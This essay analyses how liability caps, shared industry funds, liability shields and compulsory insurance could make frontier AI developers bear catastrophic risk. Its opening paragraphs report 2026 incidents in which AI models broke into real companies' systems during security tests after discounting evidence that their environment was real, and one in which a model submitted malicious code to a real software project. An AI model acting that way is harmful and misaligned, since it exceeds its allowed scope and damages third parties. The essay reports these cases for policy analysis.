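In the summer of 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, which it analyzed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models that their environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

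Some hypothetical numbers show what each rule would charge. One such break-in costs an outside company $2 million, and the test had a 5 percent chance of causing one. The test also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million.

| Rule | Victim loses $2 million | Victim loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, if the developer is liable | $2 million | $0 |
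| California fine, if the developer broke no duty | $0 | $0 |
| California fine for one violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Compensation plus punitive damages at 9 to 1 | $20 million | $0 |
| Compensation plus Weil's damages, at one-tenth weight | $22 million | $0 |
| Compensation plus Weil's damages, at full weight | $202 million | $0 |
| Act-based fine, if the state catches one in five | $50 million | $50 million |
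| Risk fee, paid before the test | $10 million | $10 million |

The full version of Weil's damages, the act-based fine and the risk fee all cost the developer about $10 million on average for the catastrophic risk. With the fee, the developer pays a modest sum every time instead of the rare, large sums it would pay under Weil's rule.

Whether these incidents deserve full weight under Weil's formula depends on what would have prevented them. Checking the network connection would easily have stopped the break-ins but would do little to reduce the risk from the same model once customers were using it online, which argues for a low weight. Training the models to take evidence of real victims seriously would probably reduce both risks, which argues for a high one. In a lawsuit, the developer's lawyers would therefore emphasize the network connection, while the victim's would emphasize the models'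 recklessness.

Weil's rule also charges nothing when nobody loses money. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted, so there would be no damages to multiply. An act-based rule could still apply. For example, a legislature could require anyone running a dangerous test to confirm beforehand that the model can't reach outside systems, which is nearly as easy to check as a hotel's sprinklers. But the tester here was a government body, which had left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. A fine would only have moved public money around, and Weil doubts that financial penalties do much to influence officials.

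## Liability caps and shared industry funds

A company's assets limit what a court can collect from it, and some laws set a lower limit, called a liability cap, on what it must pay for one incident. American nuclear and offshore oil companies operate under caps, and several recent bills would protect AI developers in a similar way. Other proposals would expand liability, including one that would make a developer's rivals pay for harm that the developer can't afford to cover.

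### What a cap does to care

A cap weakens a developer's incentive to be careful only if it is lower than both the harm and the company's assets. The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion, and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Under strict liability without a cap, a precaution that halves that chance would save the developer $500 million on average. With a $20 billion cap, it would save only $100 million. A $200 billion cap would change nothing, because the developer would run out of money first.

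The effect of a fixed cap grows with the company. A $20 billion cap wouldn't affect a start-up with $10 billion in assets, but it would protect most of the same company's assets once they reached $500 billion.

Legislatures usually cap liability to attract investment, since investors may not fund a nuclear plant if one accident could cost the company everything it owns. This argument is weak for frontier AI, because investors bought shares in Anthropic's public offering even though no American law caps what the company would owe for a catastrophe.

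A cap lets a company insure everything it might owe, which it can't do if its liability is unlimited. Legislatures can also offer a cap in exchange for more certain compensation. Suppose the victims of a $40 billion accident have a one-in-four chance of proving negligence, so they would collect $10 billion on average. If the company had to pay without proof of negligence, up to a cap of $15 billion, the victims would do better on average and wouldn't have to wait for a trial about fault.

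A legislature could set the cap based on the precautions it wants companies to take. If a precaution costs *c* and cuts the chance of disaster by *d*, a developer under strict liability will take it only if the cap is above *c*/*d*. For a $150 million security measure that cuts the chance by 2 percentage points, the cap must be above $7.5 billion. For a $3 billion precaution that cuts it by half a percentage point, the cap must be above $600 billion.

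For nuclear power, Congress instead set the cap at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover about $20 billion for one AI company. A cap at that level would be high enough for the security measure but far too low for the $3 billion precaution.

### The nuclear industry's cap

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear plants. The Act combines a liability cap with a fund that all reactor owners pay into after a serious accident. The next table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

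| Layer | Amount for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the plant site | $500 million | The plant's insurers |
| Charge of $158.0 million on each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | All reactor owners |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | About $750 million | All reactor owners |
| Total | About $16.3 billion | |
| Anything above that | No set amount | Congress decides |

Owners pay the charge, called a retrospective premium, only if an accident does more than $500 million of damage. The law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners could take more than six years to pay in full. That protects them from a sudden bill but may keep victims waiting. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress has to consider further compensation, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

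After a nuclear accident, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner, even if the accident does $10 billion of damage. The prospect of losing a reactor gives owners a strong reason to be careful, but the liability rules add little to it. They leave safety mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine owners and shut down plants.

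The Act has worked well for small accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit was not resolved until 2003. No American accident has ever used up the first layer of insurance, so the shared fund remains untested.

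Media reports put the damage to the public from Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

#### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies don't have to pay or insure against the full cost of a severe accident. Supporters say it provides a reliable source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers.

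The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the chance of an accident. Suppose an accident at a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, leaving about $74 billion above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected damage above the cap is $7.4 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in a million, it is only $74,000. The NRC puts the average premium for the first $500 million of cover at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, so the subsidy could be about seven times the premium or about 7% of it.

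This calculation also overstates how much the cap reduces victims' compensation. A utility with $10 billion couldn't pay for $90 billion of damage even if its liability were unlimited. Without the Act, the other reactor owners would normally owe nothing, so the victims might collect $10 billion instead of $16.3 billion. A cap can leave victims better off if it comes with a fund that other companies have to pay into.

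Congress exempts small reactors (under 100 megawatts) from the shared fund and requires them to carry at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers damage above the required insurance, up to $560 million in total. A legislature that exempted AI start-ups from a similar fund would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay for their accidents too, since a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

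### Why the cap didn't limit what BP paid

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes companies strictly liable for oil spills, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains. When BP's well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the Act made the company responsible for all cleanup costs but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million.

BP paid far more than its liability cap. It set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration and formally waived the cap in October 2010, according to Claims Journal (2010). The EPA also lists a $14.9 billion civil settlement with BP in 2015.

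BP could not have relied on the cap anyway. The Act removes it if gross negligence or a violation of federal safety rules caused the spill. In the filing that waived the cap, BP (2010) denied gross negligence, but a federal judge found the company grossly negligent in 2014. The cap also didn't cover civil fines for pollution. Anadarko, which owned part of the well, was fined $159.5 million, more than twice the $75 million cap.

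BP was also rich and had a large American business to protect. A small drilling company might have insisted on the cap. BP noted in its filing that its partners had not expressly waived the cap. *Liability and Compensation Issues* raises the possibility that BP could have refused to pay claims. A trust fund, financed mostly by a tax on each barrel of oil, would then have covered costs above the cap, but only up to $1 billion per incident. A legislature that sets a low cap for AI developers can't assume that the next company to cause a disaster will volunteer to pay more than the cap.

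### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The idea comes from the state associations that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails.

Each rival would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $400 billion of harm. It pays everything it has, and its four rivals owe the remaining $300 billion. If the rivals account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of their combined risk, they pay $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

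A shared fund gives a developer's rivals a reason to watch it before anything goes wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost the developer $100 billion and its four rivals $300 billion in total. A $1.5 billion precaution would halve that chance. It would save the developer only $500 million on average, so the developer wouldn't buy it alone. But it would also save the rivals $1.5 billion on average. If they contributed $1.1 billion and the developer paid the remaining $400 million, everyone would save more than they spent.

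Friedman expects developers to sign agreements on safety practices and outside audits. They might also form a joint insurer, as many large law firms have, which could charge careless members more or refuse them extra coverage. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman adds that developers would have more reason to share tools for controlling models. Such tools are hard to sell at a profit because others can copy them, but under this plan a developer would save money whenever a rival used one.

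All of this depends on courts holding the developer liable. As Friedman acknowledges, companies that rarely lose in court have little reason to worry about one another's debts.

#### Free riding

Each developer might leave the monitoring to the others. Suppose an audit costs $100 million and would cut the chance of the $300 billion shortfall by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving would be $300 million across the four rivals, but only $75 million each if they had equal shares, so none would pay for the audit alone. They could split the cost at $25 million each, and four companies can agree to do that far more easily than four hundred could.

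A developer in a country without the rule would be harder to deal with. It could benefit from shared safety tools without helping to pay for disasters, and its lower costs would give it an advantage over the members.

#### Collusion and silence

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also fix prices or hinder new competitors. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the antitrust laws allow. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests writing an explicit exemption into the statute.

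A narrow antitrust exemption could let companies share test results and incident reports but not prices or release plans. However, delaying a release is sometimes the most important precaution, and companies might also delay releases to limit competition. The exemption could therefore let companies agree on a delay only with a regulator's approval and for a fixed period.

Shared liability might also encourage developers to hide each other's mistakes. At present, a company can gain customers by exposing a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model. If it had to help pay for the damage, it would lose money by giving victims evidence that helped them win. The government would therefore need to penalize any company in the fund that concealed evidence, even if it had nothing to do with the accident.

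#### Careful companies

A careful developer could lose billions of dollars because of a competitor it had no control over. Friedman's formula is supposed to reduce this unfairness by charging safer companies less, but like a risk fee based on computing power, it measures size rather than care.

Linking each company's share to its audit results would give companies a reason to improve safety. If a good audit reduced a company's share of the $300 billion bill from 30 percent to 20 percent, the company would save $30 billion after a disaster. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected saving would be $300 million, enough to fund substantial safety work. The auditors would need to resist pressure from companies with that much at stake.

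#### A disaster that bankrupts everyone

If five developers have $100 billion each, the fund can pay for at most $500 billion of harm. A $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt all of them and still leave half the damage unpaid. The fund might hold less, because customers and investors could abandon the whole industry after a bad enough accident. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no group of AI companies could pay.

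Bankrupting the careful developers could also be dangerous, since they might be best able to stop the model that was causing the damage. Congress avoided this problem in nuclear power by capping the charge for each reactor. An AI fund could likewise cap each rival's payment at a share of its assets and spread it over several years. The cap would reduce both the compensation and developers' incentive to monitor one another, but it would make the fund more credible, because a government might well cancel the debt if every major developer were about to fail.

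#### When the rivals start to pay

Sharing the cost creates a risk of moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. A developer with $100 billion therefore stands to lose all of it with or without the fund.

He also considers starting the shared payments earlier, in case the failing company is close to an important safety breakthrough. But if rivals started paying above $20 billion, the developer responsible for the harm would have the same incentives as under a $20 billion cap. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer would have to repay over time. This would restore some of the incentive, provided the developer survived and made enough money.

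### Unlimited liability or a shield

Other proposals differ over whether a developer should owe anything for a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their models, with no limit on damages. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

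The totals can come from a single accident or accumulate over twelve months. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed two people a week, the deaths would pass the threshold within a year, so the bill would also cover some diffuse harm. The families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the deaths.

The bill would let victims collect full damages from any one frontier developer whose work contributed to the model. That developer could then seek a share from the others. Like Friedman's plan, this would give victims more companies to collect from, but a rival that had no part in the model wouldn't be liable. Developers that release a model's weights would also remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This might make some of them stop releasing weights, which could reduce the risk but would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies.

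Under the bill, a parent company would count as a developer only if it had day-to-day control over a model's development, training, testing or release. That is close to the test in *Bestfoods*, so a parent might avoid liability by letting its subsidiary run itself. The bill also doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets.

The best argument for strict liability is that victims can't see how a developer designed and tested its model, so they may be unable to prove negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes this argument and adds that frontier AI, like blasting or storing explosives, remains highly risky even with safeguards. Unlike negligence, strict liability also affects the decision to release a model.

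#### Shields for developers

Under a liability shield, or safe harbor, a developer owes no damages for certain harms if it meets set conditions. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have protected a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and published a transparency report. The developer would have lost this protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

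The shield would have applied to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, if they involved weapons of mass destruction or certain conduct by a model acting on its own. Read literally, these terms would have meant that a developer could owe $900 million if its model destroyed $900 million of property, but nothing if it destroyed $1.1 billion of property.

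OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. OpenAI withdrew its support on May 12 and backed the audit bill that Illinois later adopted (X-Risk Daily, *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois*, 2026). Ten days later, the state senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

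The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would combine a conditional liability shield with public disclosures about models. Lummis emphasizes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would remain responsible for checking its output. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, but not over everything the model does.

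*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains a good argument for shields, which is that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be frank about their practices and so help others prevent harm. A shield might therefore remove one reason for developers to keep their frameworks vague.

The Illinois shield would have left developers with a similar reason, because they would have had to follow their own protocols to qualify. The bill required only a "high-level summary" of their tests, thresholds and safeguards.

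### What a cap needs alongside it

A cap or shield can encourage care if developers qualify for it only by taking real precautions. The next table uses the earlier example of the developer with $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution halves that chance. In every row, liability is strict unless the cap or shield applies.

| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
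|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $20 billion cap for everyone | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion cap only with the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| Full shield only with the precaution | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Full shield for publishing a safety plan | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A conditional cap works much like a negligence rule and has the same weaknesses. Courts must be able to check whether the condition was met, and they may also require proof of causation, as the Oil Pollution Act does. Requiring that proof could cut the saving to $500 million, the same as with no cap.

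None of these savings would persuade the developer to buy a precaution that costs $3 billion. A cap therefore needs to leave act-based fines in place. If the state catches one violator in five, the fine for skipping the precaution would have to exceed $14.5 billion under the $20 billion cap for everyone, or $10.5 billion under the conditional cap, to make the precaution worth buying. Congress already has the government pay all the damages its nuclear contractors owe for an accident, while allowing it to fine them for breaking safety rules.

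A fee for the risk above the cap would provide the remaining incentive without requiring the state to detect a violation. With a $20 billion cap, $980 billion of the disaster is uncovered. A fee equal to the expected uncovered harm would be $9.8 billion without the precaution and $4.9 billion with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $4.9 billion in fees and $100 million in expected damages, for a total of $5 billion, which is what the precaution is worth to society. The government could put the fees into a fund for future victims, so that Congress wouldn't have to raise all the money after a disaster.

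The fee has to fall when a developer takes the precaution, so someone has to estimate how much safer the model has become. If nobody can do that well, it is better to combine the cap with safety rules than with a fee. Chen, in an economic model of AI liability, finds that charging more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve welfare when extreme harm is too large for full liability. But regulation can be better than liability at getting developers to do research specifically on extreme risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that liability is inadequate on its own and that governments or independent experts need the power to investigate models and reduce their risks in advance.

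A full shield would also give developers less reason to buy insurance against lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless they are liable for it.

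## Requiring developers to carry insurance

A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because the policy would mostly pay debts the company could never have paid itself. A legislature that wants developers to insure against catastrophes therefore has to require it, as most states do with drivers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927 and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

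### What a premium does

Suppose a law requires a developer to carry $20 billion of liability insurance, and the chance of an accident that uses up the whole amount is 0.5 percent a year. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year, so it has to charge at least that much plus its expenses and a profit. If the developer halves the chance of an accident and the insurer notices, the developer saves $50 million a year in premiums, whether or not an accident ever happens.

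Insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful they are and so has to charge careful and careless ones the same premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes two forms of this moral hazard. A company that could have paid for an accident itself no longer has to, and a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway has slightly less to lose because it has already spent some of its money on the premium.

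The next table applies this to two strictly liable developers that each carry $20 billion of insurance. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The last three columns show how much the precaution would save the developer each year, on average.

| Developer's assets | Harm from the accident | No insurance | Premium reflects care | Premium ignores care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
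| $1 billion | $20 billion | $2.5 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | $2.5 million | About $52 million | About $2 million |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | $250 million | About $300 million | About $250 million |

Well-priced insurance gives the small developer about 20 times as much incentive to be careful. It adds much less to the large developer's incentive, because that developer already had $100 billion to lose. Neither developer's incentive comes close to the $2.5 billion a year that the precaution is worth to society when the disaster would cost $1 trillion.

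An insurer that pays at most $20 billion doesn't count harm above that limit when it sets the premium, so it has no reason to offer a discount for precautions that would keep a disaster to $50 billion instead of $500 billion.

### Setting the minimum

Insurance requirements usually set an amount that a company's insurance and assets together have to reach. If that amount were $20 billion, a developer with $100 billion in assets wouldn't have to buy any insurance, while one with $1 billion would need about $19 billion of it.

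A legislature could instead use the minimum-asset rule discussed earlier, which avoids moral hazard but shuts out companies that could have afforded the premium. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If insurers can't, either one may be better.

Shavell models individuals, some of whom can't afford the premium even though their activity does more good than harm. He notes that companies can borrow against future profits, so this problem matters less for them. A developer that can raise billions of dollars for chips can presumably raise $100 million for insurance.

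In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh rework the model for precautions that make an accident smaller instead of less likely. They find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity entirely could be best. AI developers need both kinds of precaution, since testing makes an accident less likely and a quick shutdown limits the damage. The theory therefore doesn't settle which requirement suits them.

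A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, restores some of the incentive to prevent accidents that insurance removes. With a $2 billion deductible and a premium that doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, halving a 0.5 percent annual chance of an accident would save the developer an average of $5 million a year instead of nothing. But a start-up without $2 billion can't pay the deductible, so the law might also have to require it to set the money aside.

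Many large companies own an insurance subsidiary, called a captive, that covers only its parent. Trout expects that Google and Microsoft would use theirs to satisfy an insurance mandate, and he would forbid this. A captive's reserves could help pay victims, but because the developer controls the captive, the captive is unlikely to charge it more for taking risks. If the biggest developers insured themselves, outside insurers would have only start-ups as customers and might not find it worthwhile to learn how to insure AI developers.

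### Oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas companies to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover, according to the American Economic Association. Insurers based each company's premium on its safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The law should therefore have mattered most to small companies, which could previously escape large cleanup bills by going bankrupt.

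In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's administrative data to measure the effects. Small companies' environmental results improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The rest had been expensive to extract and may have done more harm than good.

This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can work on judgment-proof companies, and it shows that part of the effect comes from moving the work to other companies. A mandate for AI might likewise move frontier development from start-ups to richer companies, leaving fewer competitors. That would improve safety only if the richer companies were more careful, as they were in Texas.

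The Texas result applies less well to OpenAI or Google because it concerns small firms in an old industry, where insurers could look up a driller's record. Frontier developers are few and large, and none has a record of catastrophes that an insurer could learn from.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have sold policies against hacking for several decades, with less encouraging results. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued from that experience that liability and insurance can do only a limited amount for AI safety. As Trout summarizes their work, insurers struggle to tell which companies are riskier. They rely on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

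Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers help clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who conceal damaging information, even though this makes harm more likely. A liability insurer loses money when its client loses in court, so it can gain from hiding evidence as well as from preventing accidents. An AI developer's insurer would have the same incentive to hide evidence. Strict liability and a separate penalty for concealment would both reduce that incentive.

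*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, instead credits cyber insurers' requirements with improving security at many companies. It notes that applicants have to fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards, and that those with good safeguards pay less. Allen agrees, arguing that insurers shaped corporate security while Congress passed only narrow laws.

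Trout gives the example of insurers that cover a company only if it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. That is a real safeguard, but the fact that insurers require it doesn't show how many break-ins they prevented. Their profits don't show this either, because an insurer can make money from careless clients as long as it charges them enough. Even in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers' losses on cyber policies came to only 32.4 percent of premiums.

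Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude premiums have some use. A premium based on the size of a developer's business gives the developer a reason to deploy its models less widely, though not to make them safer. He thinks competition pushes developers to deploy too much, so he would count less deployment as a benefit.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance has made some industries safer and others more careless. Trout theorizes that this is because insurers can improve safety only where companies' own incentives are poor. A company whose product hurts its buyers loses customers, so it already has some reason to be careful. Incentives are usually much worse for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during a test and attacks a hospital.

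The insurer must also have good reason to work on prevention. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can sell small policies for a new risk and wait to see what claims arrive, but it can't do that when a single claim could ruin it. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance sometimes led to more harm when leaks were small and frequent, but reduced harm from catastrophes such as oil spills.

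Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers U.S. reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates as riskier. Trout also favors mutuals, insurers owned by their customers. A mutual's members bear each other's losses, like the rivals in Friedman's plan, so they have reason to watch one another.

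Under a negligence rule, a single specialist insurer covering every frontier developer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay even if every developer were equally careless, so it would save money by making them all safer.

Insurance does little about diffuse harm, because an insurer can charge a low premium if hardly anyone sues. Harms that take decades to appear are also difficult to insure, as insurers learned from asbestos. By the time the claims arrive, it is too late to raise the customer's premium, and the customer may no longer exist.

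### A narrow mandate

Trout wants to require insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for specific catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of at least about $2 billion from an outside insurer with a high financial rating. The policy couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although ordinary policies nearly always exclude nuclear harm and infrastructure failures.

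He contrasts this with a mandate that makes thousands of companies buy $100 million policies for AI harms in general. Insurers would probably sell those policies, but would exclude catastrophes if allowed and put little effort into each customer.

#### How much insurers can supply

Trout's estimate that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company is based on other industries. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and some companies hold several. The estimate is a guess about what insurers could cover if they were willing, and at present they aren't willing to cover that much. Insurers told him that a few in the industry might cover an AI developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He thinks a developer seeking more than $500 million in coverage would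 probably find no seller.

At those prices, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the annual chance of a full loss were 0.5 percent, the insurer would expect to pay out only $1.5 million a year. Cyber policies usually cost between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the limit. AI policies cost more because insurers know little about AI. Since most of the price covers that uncertainty, a developer that reduced its risk might see little change in its premium.

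Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten, if they don't, to make insurance companies form a joint pool to cover them. The mutual should be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the models.

A mutual with five members would be fragile at first. If each member had $2 billion of cover and paid 6 to 10 percent of that a year, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion annually, and a single full loss would use up at least two years of premiums. If each had $20 billion of cover and paid only its expected annual loss of $100 million, a full loss would use up 40 years of premiums. The members would have to put in a lot of money at the start, or the mutual would have to buy its own insurance from other insurers.

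The mutual would also belong to the companies whose risks it judged. All five might prefer low premiums and easy inspections, in which case it would act like a shared captive insurer. Trout would guard against this by requiring the mutual to hold a high financial rating, which it could lose if it charged too little. But rating agencies would have to judge the same unfamiliar risks.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Allen lists among the early specialist AI insurers. Trout says the company didn't fund this research. A mandate could bring business to firms like it, although the mutual he prefers might compete with them.

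### What insurers sold in 2026

Most of the insurance industry moved away from covering AI risk in 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed that year to exclude AI from future policies, according to Allen, and state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this would let the insurer refuse to pay whenever someone suing its client merely alleged that AI was used.

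Some of these filings may have no immediate effect. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the insurer AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option for later. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

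Other insurers are selling policies written for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its clients' AI agents, block their dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring would bring Harbor close to the theory's ideal of an insurer that can see how careful its customer is. But Harbor had recently raised only $10 million, and Allen puts the limit of such specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

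Developers can buy somewhat more. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5 percent of Trout's $20 billion. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

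In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it, so lack of demand isn't the main obstacle. These buyers were mostly ordinary businesses worried about their own use of AI. Insuring them poses a different problem, because insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day.

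Allen worries that insurers are becoming regulators by default and that their refusals to provide coverage will slow the use of AI. A mandate would give them more power over developers, since a refusal could stop a company from training or releasing a model. The insurer would answer to its owners for that decision, but other people would receive the model's benefits and suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

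### Pricing something that hasn't happened

The strongest reason for insurers' caution is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Insurers faced the same problem with nuclear power, and Trout thinks they handled it well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The government's main study at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

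The comparison slightly overstates how well insurers judge risk. They charge more when they are unsure, so a high premium may reflect caution more than knowledge of the risk. Their policies also cover only the first layer of damage, before the shared industry fund pays, so they have never had to price a full meltdown. And a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while AI developers replace their best models every few months.

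Insurers handled terrorism risk badly. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event in the history of insurance. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with little data, but not one they haven't thought of. The coronavirus pandemic fits this pattern. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

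Insurers have clearly considered AI disasters, since they are excluding them from coverage, but they may still fail to foresee exactly how one would happen. Trout suggests that the mandate could make insurers search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government's help. He also points out that regulators would struggle just as much to estimate the risk. But unlike an insurer, a regulator doesn't have to set a price, so it can ban a dangerous practice without knowing the exact odds.

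### The government as the last insurer

After the 2001 attacks, insurers stopped offering terrorism cover until the government stepped in. Allen proposes a similar federal backstop for AI, in which the government would help pay for catastrophic losses that spread through the economy. Insurers could then sell policies without risking bankruptcy.

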